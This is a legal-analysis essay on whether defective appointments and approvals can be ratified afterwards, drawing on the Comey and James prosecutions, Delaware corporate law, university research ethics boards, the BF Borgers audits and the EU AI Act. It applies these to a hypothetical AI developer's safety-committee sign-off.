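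Richardson cited this as evidence that the Supreme Court accepts ratification inside government. It is weak evidence, because the new appointments meant the members would have held their seats lawfully even if the ratification had no effect.

The case is also hard to reconcile with Richardson's own rule that ratification can cure "acts but not agents". Becerra ratified appointments, not the members' recommendations. Under that rule, ratifying the appointments could not have repaired any recommendation from before 2023. Someone with the power to adopt the recommendation would have had to adopt it specifically.

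Suppose an AI developer's chief executive appointed the weapons specialist from the earlier example without authority, and the full board later ratifies the appointment. The specialist can vote from then on, but under Richardson's rule her earlier votes still have to be addressed separately. The board can avoid this problem by appointing her itself, even if the chief executive finds her. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* describes a similar rule for federal officers, under which subordinates can probably help select candidates if the proper authority makes the final choice.

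### The failed ratification in the Halligan cases

The charges against James Comey and Letitia James show how ratification can fail. Federal law lets the Attorney General appoint an interim US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor in a district, for 120 days. After that, the district's judges may appoint one. Erik Siebert served 120 days in eastern Virginia, and the judges then kept him on. According to news reports, he doubted that the cases against Comey and James were viable. He resigned under pressure in September 2025, and the Attorney General appointed Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never been a prosecutor.

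Three days later Halligan obtained the charges against Comey, five days before the time limit for charging him expired. On 31 October, while both defendants were challenging her appointment, the Attorney General made Halligan a "Special Attorney" with effect from September and ratified what she had done in front of the grand juries.

The Attorney General based the ratification on her "review of the grand jury proceedings". But the government did not receive a complete transcript of Comey's proceedings until 5 November. After Judge Cameron McGowan Currie raised this at a hearing, the Attorney General ratified the Comey charges again.

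The U.S. Department of Justice, in *United States' Consolidated Response in Opposition to the Motions to Dismiss* (2025), argued that Halligan was at least a de facto officer, and that undoing the countless decisions prosecutors make would cause chaos. It also argued that any error was harmless, because the grand jury had made its own decision and the Attorney General could have sent Halligan before it under a different title. The department called the defect "at most a paperwork error" and argued that, if the court disagreed, the Attorney General had cured it by ratifying the charges.

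Currie rejected all of this on 24 November 2025. In *Comey*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2025) relied on *Ryder* to reject the de facto argument. The court also concluded that the error could not be harmless, because Halligan had acted alone in a process that prosecutors almost completely control.

Currie found that the Attorney General lacked the power needed for ratification both in September, when Halligan presented the Comey case, and on 31 October, when the Attorney General tried to ratify it. In September the Attorney General could not have authorized Halligan to present the case, because Halligan was not a government attorney. By 31 October the time limit for charging Comey had passed. A statute gives prosecutors six more months after a court dismisses charges, but no court had yet dismissed these. The time limit was not a problem in James's case,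 because it had not expired.

Currie warned that if the government were right, it could send "any private citizen off the street" to obtain charges and approve them afterwards, which she wrote "cannot be the law."

Currie's reasoning about September can be challenged. Ratification is needed only when the person who acted had no authority, so Halligan's lack of authority cannot by itself rule it out. Under agency law, the test is whether the Attorney General could have authorized the act, and she could have made Halligan a special attorney that day. Currie might have done better to use the limit in *Wille*, which the Fourth Circuit had decided on the day of the first ratification. Presenting a criminal case alone to a grand jury takes far more discretion than signing a rule for publication.

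Currie's warning about the private citizen is more persuasive. If a superior can approve anyone's work afterwards, the rules on appointment matter only when the superior dislikes the result. The history also undermines the "paperwork" argument. The last lawfully appointed prosecutor reportedly had doubts about the cases, and under Currie's reading the judges should have chosen his successor, who might never have sought charges.

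Currie dismissed the cases without prejudice, which left the government free to try again. Two new grand juries reportedly declined to charge James in December 2025. If the ratification had worked, she would have faced trial on charges that a properly run process did not produce. In Comey's case, the Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear whether the six-month extension applies to charges that were void from the start.

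The government appealed, and the Fourth Circuit heard the case in Richmond on 15 September 2026 (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the prosecutions, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

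### Whether a committee can ratify a safety sign-off

No court seems to have decided whether a committee can ratify an AI safety approval. A company's own committee would fall under corporate law, and Delaware has a separate statute for ratifying defective corporate acts. But the agency-law conditions are still useful for identifying the difficulties.

One issue is who had the power to make the decision at the original date. In March the hypothetical developer had no validly composed safety committee. If its bylaws also let the full board approve models, the board could have approved this one in March and can ratify it in October. If only the committee had that power, the new committee would be adopting a decision that nobody could validly have made in March. The developer could still ratify in that case under the Third Circuit's relaxed approach, but not under Currie's strict one.

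Timing may be a greater obstacle. If the bylaws require approval *before* release, the new committee can no longer provide it once the model is public, just as the Solicitor General could no longer file in time. The developer could reply that the Supreme Court was protecting a deadline set by Congress and the rights of an opponent who had already won, whereas a company sets its own bylaws. Even if that answers a shareholder's objection, it is a poor answer to a patient whom the review was supposed to protect.

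The requirement of a considered judgment is even harder to meet, because a sign-off is a highly discretionary decision rather than a ministerial act. The developer's bylaws call for three independent members so that those people will weigh the evidence themselves, and a later committee cannot supply that judgment by endorsing the old minutes.

If the new members read every test report and reach their own view, as Spinrad said he did with the dolphin rule, they have done all the work of deciding again, and ratification adds only the earlier date. That date helps the developer because it covers the months when the model had no valid approval. It may also help a hospital that wants its own records in order, but it doesn't make the model safer.

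The requirement that a body know the material facts before ratifying a decision protects the public. If the committee whose staff left out the pathogen tests votes again without learning about them, its vote doesn't ratify the original decision. Once the committee knows about the tests, it will probably not want to ratify.

### March evidence or October evidence

A sign-off is a judgment on the evidence available at a particular date. A committee voting in October on whether to ratify a sign-off from March must therefore decide whether to use only the evidence available in March or all the evidence available by October.

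Suppose the developer's policy allows release only if no more than 5 in 1,000 attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeed. In March, testers recorded 2 successes per 1,000 attempts. In August, someone published a method that succeeds 80 times in 1,000. The March result supports approval, but the evidence available by October rules it out.

The case for using the March evidence is that ratification gives an approval effect from March, so it should rest on what a competent committee could have known then. Nobody in March could have tested a trick that did not yet exist, and it would be unfair to call the release reckless because of it. The consultant's contract also had nothing to do with the trick, so a challenger who uses the membership defect to bring in later evidence gets a second chance for an unrelated reason.

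The waste company in *Advanced Disposal* similarly argued that the workers' opinions might have shifted since the 60–58 vote, so a new election could come out differently. Smith replied that Walsh was ratifying his own conduct of the election, not the voters' choices, and that the company simply wanted another try.

But the main argument for using current evidence is that a safety approval, unlike an election that settles who won on a given day, lets the developer keep exposing people to the model. A committee that ratified on the March figures would be allowing continued use of a model it knows fails the committee's own test. The rule that a ratifier must have the power to act today also supports using current evidence. If the committee may approve only models that meet the limit, it has no power in October to approve this one. Spinrad's phrase "was and remains necessary" covered both dates,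 and a safety committee could reasonably be required to state that an approval was justified when it was given and still is.

Current evidence also has weaknesses. By October, hospitals depend on the model, so refusing approval would be far more disruptive than in March. Members may therefore read the evidence more favorably. Four of the five members also voted the first time. If the developer has updated the model since March, some of the new evidence is about a different version.

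Months of use without a disaster can also reassure people too much. If a type of disaster happens at random, *r* times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in seven months is e^(−7*r*/12), which falls below 5% only when *r* is greater than about 5. Seven months without a disaster are therefore good evidence against a rate of ten a year, but almost none against a rate of one in twenty years. The new evidence is much more useful for assessing common failures, such as wrong drug doses, than the rare catastrophes that worry safety committees most.

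The committee can avoid choosing by holding two votes, one on whether the March evidence justified the release, which bears on blame and on the developer's contracts, and another on whether use may continue given all the evidence. In the example, it could find that the release was reasonable and still order the developer to withdraw the model or fix the safeguards. If the March tests had been too thin but later ones were thorough and reassuring, it could approve the model from October and leave the earlier months unapproved. The minutes should record which evidence the members used for each vote, so that nobody later mistakes a finding about March for permission to continue.

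For an open-weight model, the vote on continued use has less effect, but the committee can still refuse to approve the next version and can require the developer to warn the hospitals about the trick.

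## Defective decisions by company boards and committees

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law would largely determine whether a flawed vote by either company's board is valid. That law is more forgiving than the law on public officials. Since 2014, a Delaware board has been able to correct many of its invalid decisions by passing a resolution, with effect from the date of the original decision.

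### How a board gets its power

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board manages the business or directs the people who do. Directors can use this power only together, either by voting at a meeting or by all agreeing in writing.

A board meeting needs a quorum, normally a majority of the board's seats, including empty ones. If four directors leave a board of seven, the other three can appoint replacements but do almost nothing else. The bylaws can lower the quorum, but not below a third of the seats.

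The board can also set up committees of directors, which have only the powers that the board's resolution or the bylaws give them. If the board asks a safety committee to review models and make recommendations, the committee's vote to "approve" a release is only advice. No committee can change the bylaws, so a safety committee that is short of independent members can't drop a bylaw that requires them. A group that includes people who aren't directors, such as an outside weapons specialist, isn't a board committee in this sense, though the company can still give it a role.

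Unlike a board's quorum, a committee's quorum is normally a majority of the members currently serving, so it shrinks as members leave. If four members of a five-seat safety committee resign, the last one can apparently approve a model alone, unless the developer has required more people in its bylaws or the board's resolution.

A decision can also fail for lack of notice. Under *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014), directors are entitled to advance notice of special meetings, which are called for a particular occasion, but not of regular ones. Delaware judges still quote an old explanation for requiring notice, that an absent director might have disagreed and persuaded the others. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of group discussion in *Williams*.

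If a director's election was invalid, that director's vote may not count, which matters most when the result was close.

### Invalid shares and a board of one

The Delaware Supreme Court took a very strict view of defective decisions in a 1991 case about STAAR Surgical. In December 1987 a bank wanted Thomas Waggoner, the chief executive, to guarantee the company's debts personally. He agreed on condition that he got voting control while the guarantees lasted. The directors discussed this by telephone for about 25 minutes, with one, a doctor, taking part between operations and another calling from his car. The minutes recorded a resolution creating special shares for Waggoner, but the board never formally adopted it, and only Waggoner signed the minutes. He later used the special shares to obtain two million ordinary ones.

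A lower court let Waggoner keep the ordinary shares because he had taken on the risk of the guarantees. In *Staar Surgical Co. v. Waggoner* (Moore, 1991), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the ordinary shares were void because the special shares were void, and that a court could not revive them out of fairness. Moore reasoned that issuing shares affects who controls a company, and that "the law properly requires certainty in such matters." This reasoning applies less well to a safety approval, which doesn't change who controls the company.

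A more recent case involved Applied Energetics, a struggling defense company with three board seats. By February 2016, George Farley was the only director left. Over the next few weeks he signed papers granting himself 25 million shares, and he also awarded himself a $150,000 annual salary. He had tried to recruit another director, but everyone he asked declined. His law firm advised him that his paperwork would do if the board "consists of only one person," and he replied that he was the only member. But the board still had three seats, so it needed two directors for a quorum.

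Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, held that the decisions Farley made as the only remaining director were invalid. Laster sits on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. Farley argued that directors can act in writing if everyone in office agrees, so his own consent was enough. Laster answered that written consent can only replace a meeting that could validly have taken place. Otherwise, the last director on any board could avoid the quorum rule by never holding a meeting. Farley had also signed one of the papers for a compensation committee, but the board had suspended that committee in 2012, so his signature did not make the decision valid.

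For years nobody seems to have argued that Farley lacked the authority to act alone. Shareholders sued him over the shares in 2017 and investors removed him in 2018 without raising the point, and the company's first complaint against him didn't mention it. People who object to an AI release may similarly argue about the model's dangers for years before anyone checks whether the committee had enough members to act.

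The company had the power to issue shares and pay salaries, but Farley had not properly authorized it to use that power. A court could still validate what he had done, and Laster left that decision for trial without permanently cancelling the shares.

### Decisions that stand unless someone objects in time

Other Delaware rulings treat defective decisions as voidable. In the Klaassen case, directors of the software company Allegro removed Eldon Klaassen as chief executive without warning him. He claimed that they had deceived him and broken a fairness rule about notice. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the removal was voidable at most. Klaassen lost because he had waited too long to challenge the removal and had behaved as though he accepted it.

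The court partly overruled four earlier decisions that seemed to treat board action as void if it breached a fairness rule. Breaching the company's own rules is more serious. In 2013, the lower court judge in the case held that a meeting called in violation of the bylaws or charter was void, as Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains When Actions Are Void* reports. The law on special meetings remains somewhat unclear. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* reads the Supreme Court as strongly implying that a decision will be void unless directors know the agenda in advance, but the court did not have to settle that point.

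The most recent major ruling favors voidability. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, the right to approve or block most company decisions. A pension fund challenged the agreement years later and won in the Court of Chancery, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The agreement was voidable at most, because the company could lawfully have reached the same result by amending its charter (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*). The fund's claim dated from 2014, and the court applied a three-year limit by analogy (HSF Kramer, 2026).

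A developer would cite *Moelis* to defend a defective safety approval, since it could lawfully have released the same model with a proper vote. A challenger would answer that Farley could also have issued his shares with a proper vote, and they were still invalid. In the hypothetical case, the committee broke a bylaw about its own membership, which resembles Farley's missing quorum more than Klaassen's missing warning. The developer would be unwise to assume the March approval is legally secure merely because nobody has objected.

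### Repairing a decision under section 204

Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware's General Corporation Law took effect on 1 April 2014. Legislators wanted to overturn precedents like *STAAR*, under which void acts could not be fixed. The sections apply to a "defective corporate act," which is an act within the company's power that is void or voidable because of a "failure of authorization." Such failures can include breaking the bylaws. Few acts are outside a company's power, because Delaware now prohibits only a few, such as issuing money and, in most cases, granting academic degrees.

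If the developer in the invented case uses section 204 in October to ratify the March approval, its full board must first adopt a resolution that identifies the approval, gives its date, describes the defect and approves the ratification. In describing the defect, the board would have to state that the committee had only two of the three independent members it needed.

The board's vote to ratify must meet the current requirements for that type of decision. Under the Delaware Code, it must also meet any stricter requirement that applied in March, including a requirement that specified directors take part. A board therefore cannot relax its requirements in September and ratify under the relaxed ones in October. A challenger would argue that at least three independent directors must support this ratification, because the bylaws gave the decision to a committee with three. The developer might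 reply that "specified directors" means named people or seats, and the section does not clearly settle the point.

Stockholders must also approve the ratification if the law, the company's rules or a contract required their vote when the original act was taken, or would require it now. They get at least 20 days' notice of the meeting where they vote. A safety approval would seldom need their vote.

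Even when stockholders don't vote on the ratification, the company must promptly notify them and those who held shares at the time of the original act. A listed company can do this in a public securities filing. The notice must include the resolution or its main contents and a warning that any challenge must be brought within 120 days.

The 120 days run from the later of the date the ratification takes effect and the date of any required notice. If the board ratified the March approval on 12 October and sent the notice on 20 October, the period would end on 17 February. After that, a stockholder could no longer argue that the defect described in the resolution made the approval void. The deadline does not apply to someone who was entitled to notice but never got it, or to a claim that the board did not follow section 204 correctly.

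A successful ratification makes the approval valid from March, but it cures only the defect that the board described. If staff had also hidden the pathogen tests from the committee, a resolution about the consultant's contract would not cure that concealment.

Section 204 also covers the election of directors. Ratifying a defective election takes effect from the date of the election, so the director's votes since then should count too. This goes further than Judge Richardson's rule for government officials, under which ratification can validate an official's acts but can't fix a defective appointment. Ratification would probably help a specialist whose election to the board had a procedural error more than it would help the consultant, because it can't change the fact that the consultant wasn't independent in March.

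The section cannot create an act that never took place. Laster drew on an earlier case, *Numoda*, which distinguished genuine attempts to act for the company from informal discussions between directors. If three members of a safety committee agreed over lunch that a model seemed fine, the company would have no decision to ratify.

A release that bypassed the committee is harder to classify. The committee made no decision, but the release was an act of the company, and not getting required board approval counts as a failure of authorization. The board could perhaps authorize the release retroactively even though nobody had reviewed the model.

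### What a court can do under section 205

The Court of Chancery can validate a defective act when the board can't or won't ratify it. Farley needed the court because he no longer controlled the company. The court can also overturn a ratification, attach conditions to it or set its effective date. In the invented case, a judge could validate the March approval on condition that independent experts retest the model within 60 days.

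The court may consider whether the people who made the decision believed they were following the rules, and whether the company and others have treated the decision as valid. The consultant's silence would count against the developer, although the other four members may have believed the committee was properly composed. The court may also compare the harm from validating the decision with the harm from refusing to validate it.

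That comparison has a serious limitation for safety decisions because the court leaves out any harm that would have happened even if the original decision had been valid. This makes sense for shares, since an investor whose holding shrank when the company issued new shares would have suffered the same loss if the paperwork had been perfect. But a model that gives a patient the wrong drug dose does the same harm whether two or three independent members approved it, so the comparison leaves out that harm too. A court could still consider the danger under its general power to weigh anything "just and equitable," but the specific factors favor the hospitals that would lose the software over the patients it might injure.

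### When someone has already said no

Ratification is meant for approvals that a company failed to obtain properly. The Court of Chancery had to decide in *Nguyen v. View* (2017) whether ratification could also cover an approval that someone had refused to give.

In 2009 View, a technology company, needed its stockholders' consent to sell new shares. Its founder and former chief executive, Paul Nguyen, owned about 70% of the common stock. According to Skadden's *Can It Be Fixed* (2018), he consented as part of a settlement over his dismissal, then withdrew his consent within the seven days the settlement allowed. View completed the sale anyway. By the time an arbitrator ruled for Nguyen, View had raised more than $500 million in four later rounds whose validity was now in doubt. Two investment firms that controlled View then converted enough of their preferred shares to gain a majority of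 the common stock, and tried to ratify the original sale and the later rounds.

According to Potter Anderson's *Paul Nguyen v. View, Inc*, the court held that section 204 did not cover the sale because Nguyen had refused to approve it when asked. The company had not simply overlooked the need for his approval. If a company could ratify a decision despite such a refusal, it could override the refusal as soon as it found a different majority.

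The court had also suggested that View lacked the corporate power to sell the shares without Nguyen's consent. That reasoning could have undermined section 204, because every defective act lacks some approval. In 2018 the legislature amended the definition of a defective act to remove that implication, as Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2018) explain. But according to the official summary of the amendment, the court could still reject a ratification if someone had deliberately withheld consent. Laster later treated the difference between a failed approval and a refusal as the core of the decision.

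The same distinction would matter if a safety committee rejected a model and the chief executive released it anyway. The board could replace two members who had voted no, and the new committee could approve the model's future use if the evidence supported it. Under *Nguyen*, the new committee could not backdate its approval to cover the months when the model was in use against the original decision.

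The March vote in the invented case is less clear. Without the consultant's vote, the committee was tied two to two. A tie looks more like a failure to approve than a refusal, but the two members who voted no might reasonably call it a refusal. Either view could be right, so the developer has good reason to ask for a fresh decision instead of revisiting the March vote.

### Nonprofits without stockholders

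OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit corporation without stock, and such corporations can use both section 204 and section 205. Zeberkiewicz and Norman write that the 2018 amendments opened these sections to nonstock corporations. Section 114 of the Delaware Code keeps both sections in force for nonprofits but exempts them from most of the surrounding rules on stock. For a nonprofit, "stockholders" in the two sections means "members" and "board" means "governing body."

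This substitution works well for a club with voting members, but many nonprofits have no members, so they would have nobody to ask for a vote and apparently nobody to notify. The board of such a nonprofit could ratify a safety approval in private, and the 120 days would start at once. A director who voted against the ratification could still go to court, but an outsider might not learn of it until the 120 days had passed. A developer with this structure could avoid the problem by promising to publish any ratification of a safety decision.

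A nonprofit's charter can also allow a quorum of less than a third of the governing body, or a different way of running the organization, so the general statute alone is not enough to judge whether its board acted validly.

### The automatic rule in the United Kingdom

UK law repairs some of these defects without any vote. Under section 161 of the Companies Act 2006, the acts of a person acting as a director are valid even if it later emerges that the person was improperly appointed, was disqualified, had left office or was not entitled to vote on the matter. If the consultant had been a director of a UK company, the company might have argued that his vote counted even though he was not entitled to cast it. The argument would be harder to make about the committee as a whole, because the section protects the acts of individual directors and does not make up for a missing member.

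The House of Lords limited an earlier version of the rule in *Morris v Kanssen* (1946). Two men, Cromie and Strelitz, had falsely recorded that Strelitz was a director of their company. They later claimed to appoint Morris as another director, and the three issued shares to themselves. Lord Simonds held that the rule applied to a defective appointment but not where there had been no appointment. He also held that Morris could not rely on having trusted appearances, because someone who acts as a director ought to find out whether the board is in order.

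The UK rule is simpler and protects people who deal with the company in good faith. Delaware's procedure seems better for safety decisions, because the board has to write down what went wrong and, in most companies, tell the stockholders. Under the UK rule, a company can keep relying on the director's vote without giving any explanation.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive and that Greg Brockman would step down as the board's chair. Altman and Brockman were two of the six directors, and the other four made the decision. Brockman wrote publicly that Altman learned of his removal on a noon video call with every director except Brockman. Brockman said he got his own call a few minutes later and learned that he was off the board.

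The four directors had a quorum under Delaware's default rule, since they were a majority of six, but it is less clear that they gave proper notice. They could not have acted in writing without Altman's and Brockman's signatures, so they needed a meeting, and Brockman's account suggests he did not know about one. If OpenAI's bylaws required notice to every director, Brockman could have argued that the decision was void. If the four broke only a general duty of fairness, the decision was probably voidable at most under *Klaassen*, where Allegro's directors had also kept their plan from their chief executive because they were worried about how he would react.

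The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but in a hurry, without advance notice to "key stakeholders" and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The review supports the board's power to dismiss him, but it doesn't establish whether Brockman received the notice due to a director, because "stakeholders" could equally mean investors and staff.

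Whether the other directors could remove Brockman from the board depended on OpenAI's own documents. In an ordinary Delaware company, stockholders can remove a director and the other directors cannot, but a nonprofit's charter can provide otherwise. If his removal was invalid, he was still entitled to notice of any later special meetings, including any at which the board chose a new interim chief executive that weekend.

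No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company announced a deal for Altman's return. He did not need to sue over notice, which would have taken far longer. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

### Whether a release needs a valid vote, and who could complain

Delaware law does not require a board to vote before its company launches a product. Officers have the duties that the bylaws or the board give them, and those usually include deciding what to sell. The release of a model can therefore be a valid act of the company even if the safety committee's approval was invalid. The approval affects the validity of the release only if the charter, the bylaws or a board resolution made it a condition.

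If the bylaws in the invented case required valid approval before release, the officers released the model without authority. The developer's contracts with hospitals would probably still bind it, because customers can normally rely on officers who appear to be authorized. The dispute would mostly be between the developer and its directors and stockholders.

A director or stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to rule on the approval under section 205. Directors who voted no have the best reason to ask. Stockholders may have little interest in stopping a profitable release, though some would sue if the model caused losses. At a nonprofit with no members, only the directors and the state attorney general are left to challenge the approval. The attorney general supervises charities and, under the Delaware Code, can also sue to stop a corporation from conducting unauthorized business.

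Patients usually cannot enforce the developer's bylaws. Section 205 lets "any other person" apply to the court if they claim that a ratification under section 204 substantially harms them, but not if they object only to the original defect. A developer that openly ratifies a defective approval may therefore give patients a chance to go to court that they would not have had if it had kept quiet.

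## What other safety systems do with approvals from a disqualified reviewer

Company law mostly lets a defective approval stand until a director or stockholder complains. In some other fields, a regulator can disqualify a reviewer without waiting for a complaint. It then has to decide what to do about the studies, accounts or products the reviewer has already approved, which may number in the thousands.

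Like a safety committee, ethics boards for medical research, company auditors and the firms that certify AI products in the European Union check someone else's work before the public relies on it. Their regulators differ widely in how they treat old approvals, and strictly worded rules don't always lead them to treat those approvals strictly.

### Studies approved without a quorum

In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board, or IRB, before it starts. Universities and hospitals usually run their own. A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, and those at the meeting must know enough to judge the study. A majority of members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns aren't scientific. If the only nonscientist leaves, the others can't approve anything that needs a quorum until a nonscientist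 returns. A member with a conflicting interest in a study can answer the board's questions but can't help review it.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces these rules. HHS publishes a list of past findings that describes actions taken without a necessary quorum as "not valid." Read literally, this means the approvals are void and the studies would have to stop until a proper board had reviewed them. OHRP and its predecessor have come close to requiring this in some cases, but in others OHRP has required nothing similar.

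The best-known case began in December 1998, when federal officials visited Duke University Medical Center. They found that its board had met without a quorum and that the number of members voting varied from study to study. Duke's director of grants and contracts also sat on the board, which the officials considered a conflict of interest. They rejected two plans from Duke to fix these problems and, on 10 May 1999, barred it from enrolling anyone in research. The Duke Chronicle (1999) reported that about 2,000 studies stopped, although researchers continued those that gave patients essential treatment.

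The ban lasted four days. Officials lifted it once Duke had produced an acceptable plan to set up a second board by 1 June, send quarterly reports and review again the projects it had approved at several meetings earlier that year. Nobody could have reviewed 2,000 studies in four days, so research resumed before anyone had rechecked the doubtful approvals. The ban put pressure on Duke's managers, who had taken five months to produce an adequate plan. It also disrupted care for some patients. James Jollis, a cardiology professor, had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of a new therapy.

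OHRP went further at Johns Hopkins in 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in a study of how the airways relax. The volunteer had inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical labeled for laboratory use only. A routine search would have found published evidence linking the chemical to lung damage, but the board that approved the study had not obtained it. OHRP also found that the Hopkins boards had never discussed most new studies at a full meeting, and that minutes did not exist for 18 of the medical school boards' last 21 meetings.

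This was a worse defect than a missing quorum, because most members had apparently not considered the studies at all. OHRP (2001) suspended all federally supported research at the Hopkins institutions and stopped new enrollment except in rare cases. Existing participants could continue only if that was in their best interest. To get the suspension lifted, Hopkins needed a plan for full boards to review every study that didn't qualify for a quicker procedure.

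A missing quorum at Howard University had much milder consequences. The university's board did not have a quorum for the entire meeting of 27 April 2011 but approved research anyway. In a letter of May 2015, HHS repeated that such actions were not valid, then accepted revised procedures and better minutes as adequate. The letter did not require a new review of the studies from that meeting. HHS responded similarly to an April 2007 meeting at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai. In January 2013, it gave the hospital until 1 March to send improved procedures and minutes that recorded votes, but did not ask the board to vote again on the old studies.

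OHRP had little reason to assume that later meetings had repaired the approvals Howard's board gave in April 2011. The rules at the time required a board to review each continuing study at least once a year, so a study approved that month should have come before the board several more times by 2015. OHRP may have thought the old approvals no longer mattered for that reason. But according to the same letter, several Howard studies had gone more than a year without that review.

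The difference between Hopkins and Howard makes more sense if OHRP cares mainly about whether anyone examined the risks. That is a reasonable priority for a safety regulator, but it gives the words "not valid" little practical meaning. A university that discovers that a meeting lacked a quorum can't tell from the rule whether to stop its studies or rewrite its procedures.

AI developers could borrow two features of this system. An approval that expires after a year limits how long a hidden defect can matter, if somebody enforces the expiry date. The Hopkins order also offers a middle course between leaving a model in use and withdrawing it. In the invented case, the developer could stop signing up new hospitals but let existing ones keep using the model if losing it would harm their patients, though this would work only for a hosted model.

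### The audits of BF Borgers

Companies that sell shares to the US public must have an independent auditor check their annual accounts. On 3 May 2024, the SEC announced a settlement with the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers. The SEC found that the firm had deliberately ignored auditing standards in work that clients used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to CFO Dive, the figure in the SEC's order is at least 1,625 filings and disclosures.

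According to the SEC (2024), staff copied their working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. At least 75% of the filings from 369 clients relied on substandard work. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both also accepted an immediate and permanent ban on auditing for SEC filings.

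According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), clients could not include audits by BF Borgers in annual reports filed from that day. A new auditor had to audit every year that an annual report covered and review any new quarterly reports. A company waiting for clearance to sell shares had to replace any figures that BF Borgers had checked. A client that dismissed the firm had four business days to announce it.

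The SEC's staff said that the order alone did not necessarily require companies to amend reports they had filed before 3 May, but that each company should consider whether those reports contained problems that needed correcting.

A company therefore had to have an audit redone only if it wanted to use the figures again. A small company's annual report usually shows two years of accounts, so for its 2024 report a former client needed a new auditor to audit 2024 and re-audit 2023. It did not need to have the 2021 audit redone unless it needed those figures for something new. This kept the work manageable but did little for investors who had bought shares in 2022 because they trusted the 2021 accounts.

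The SEC also made no exception for sound audits. If 75% of the filings relied on substandard work, the rest may have relied on proper work, but those clients had to start again too. This seems justified, because they would have struggled to prove to investors that their audits were sound. The usual evidence is the auditor's working papers, and BF Borgers had fabricated many of its own. Kecia Williams Smith, an accounting professor, likewise said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) that "those audit opinions cannot be relied on, period."

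Hundreds of companies now needed a new auditor just before their quarterly reports were due. On 20 May, the SEC (2024) gave 30 extra days, instead of the usual five, to companies that had already asked for more time. It noted that there was "a finite number of qualified replacement accountants." By the end of June, 125 former clients had hired new auditors, according to Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients*. That is about a third of the 369, although some of those companies may have left BF Borgers before the ban.

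The replacements were often small firms. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump Media, then worth $6.7 billion, hired a Phoenix firm that regulators described in 2018 as having six partners and three publicly traded audit clients. A regulator that disqualifies a large reviewer can't assume that better reviewers have time to take over, although a small firm may do excellent work.

The clients had to pay for the new audits. BF Borgers had falsely promised them that its work would meet the standards, and its failures had caused them to breach their own reporting duties. The SEC did not mention compensation for them in its announcement.

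A shortage of reviewers could be more serious for AI, since few firms are likely to have the skills for the annual audits that Illinois will require of some developers from 2028. A repeat review may also be harder. A second auditor of a company's 2023 accounts can check the same transactions as the first, but an AI developer may have changed its hosted model several times since the original review. Unless the developer kept a copy of the approved version, a new reviewer can only test a different one.

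### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes safety requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including some that form part of medical devices. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a *notified body*, a certifier designated by a national authority. The Act doesn't require this certificate for a frontier model itself, but a hospital product built on the model in the invented case might need one.

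Article 36 of the EU AI Act covers what happens to certificates when a certifier loses its designation. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, but the duties that make certificates necessary start later. They were postponed by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

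The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national certification systems. Certifiers already working under the EU's product safety laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. The changes do not appear to have amended Article 36.

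There is still so little to certify that no certifier appears to have lost its designation under the Act. That leaves no real case to compare with Duke or BF Borgers, but the procedure is detailed enough to follow in a hypothetical example.

If a national authority has good reason to think a certifier has stopped meeting the Act's requirements or is failing in its duties, it must investigate without delay and hear the certifier's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The certifier has 10 days to tell the companies whose products it certified, and the authority must make sure somebody keeps the certifier's files.

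The authority also has to assess how the change affects existing certificates and report its findings to the European Commission and the other member states within three months of notifying them of the change. It must order the certifier to suspend or withdraw any "unduly issued" certificates within a reasonable period that the authority sets. The authorities in the countries where the affected companies are based then take any measures needed to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

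Other certificates can survive, but on conditions. If the authority has only *suspended or restricted* the designation, there are two ways to keep them valid:

- Within one month, the authority confirms that the affected certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timetable for fixing the certifier's problems.
- The authority confirms that the certifier will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension, and states whether it can still monitor the old ones. If it can't, each company has three months from the suspension to confirm in writing that another certifier has temporarily taken over.

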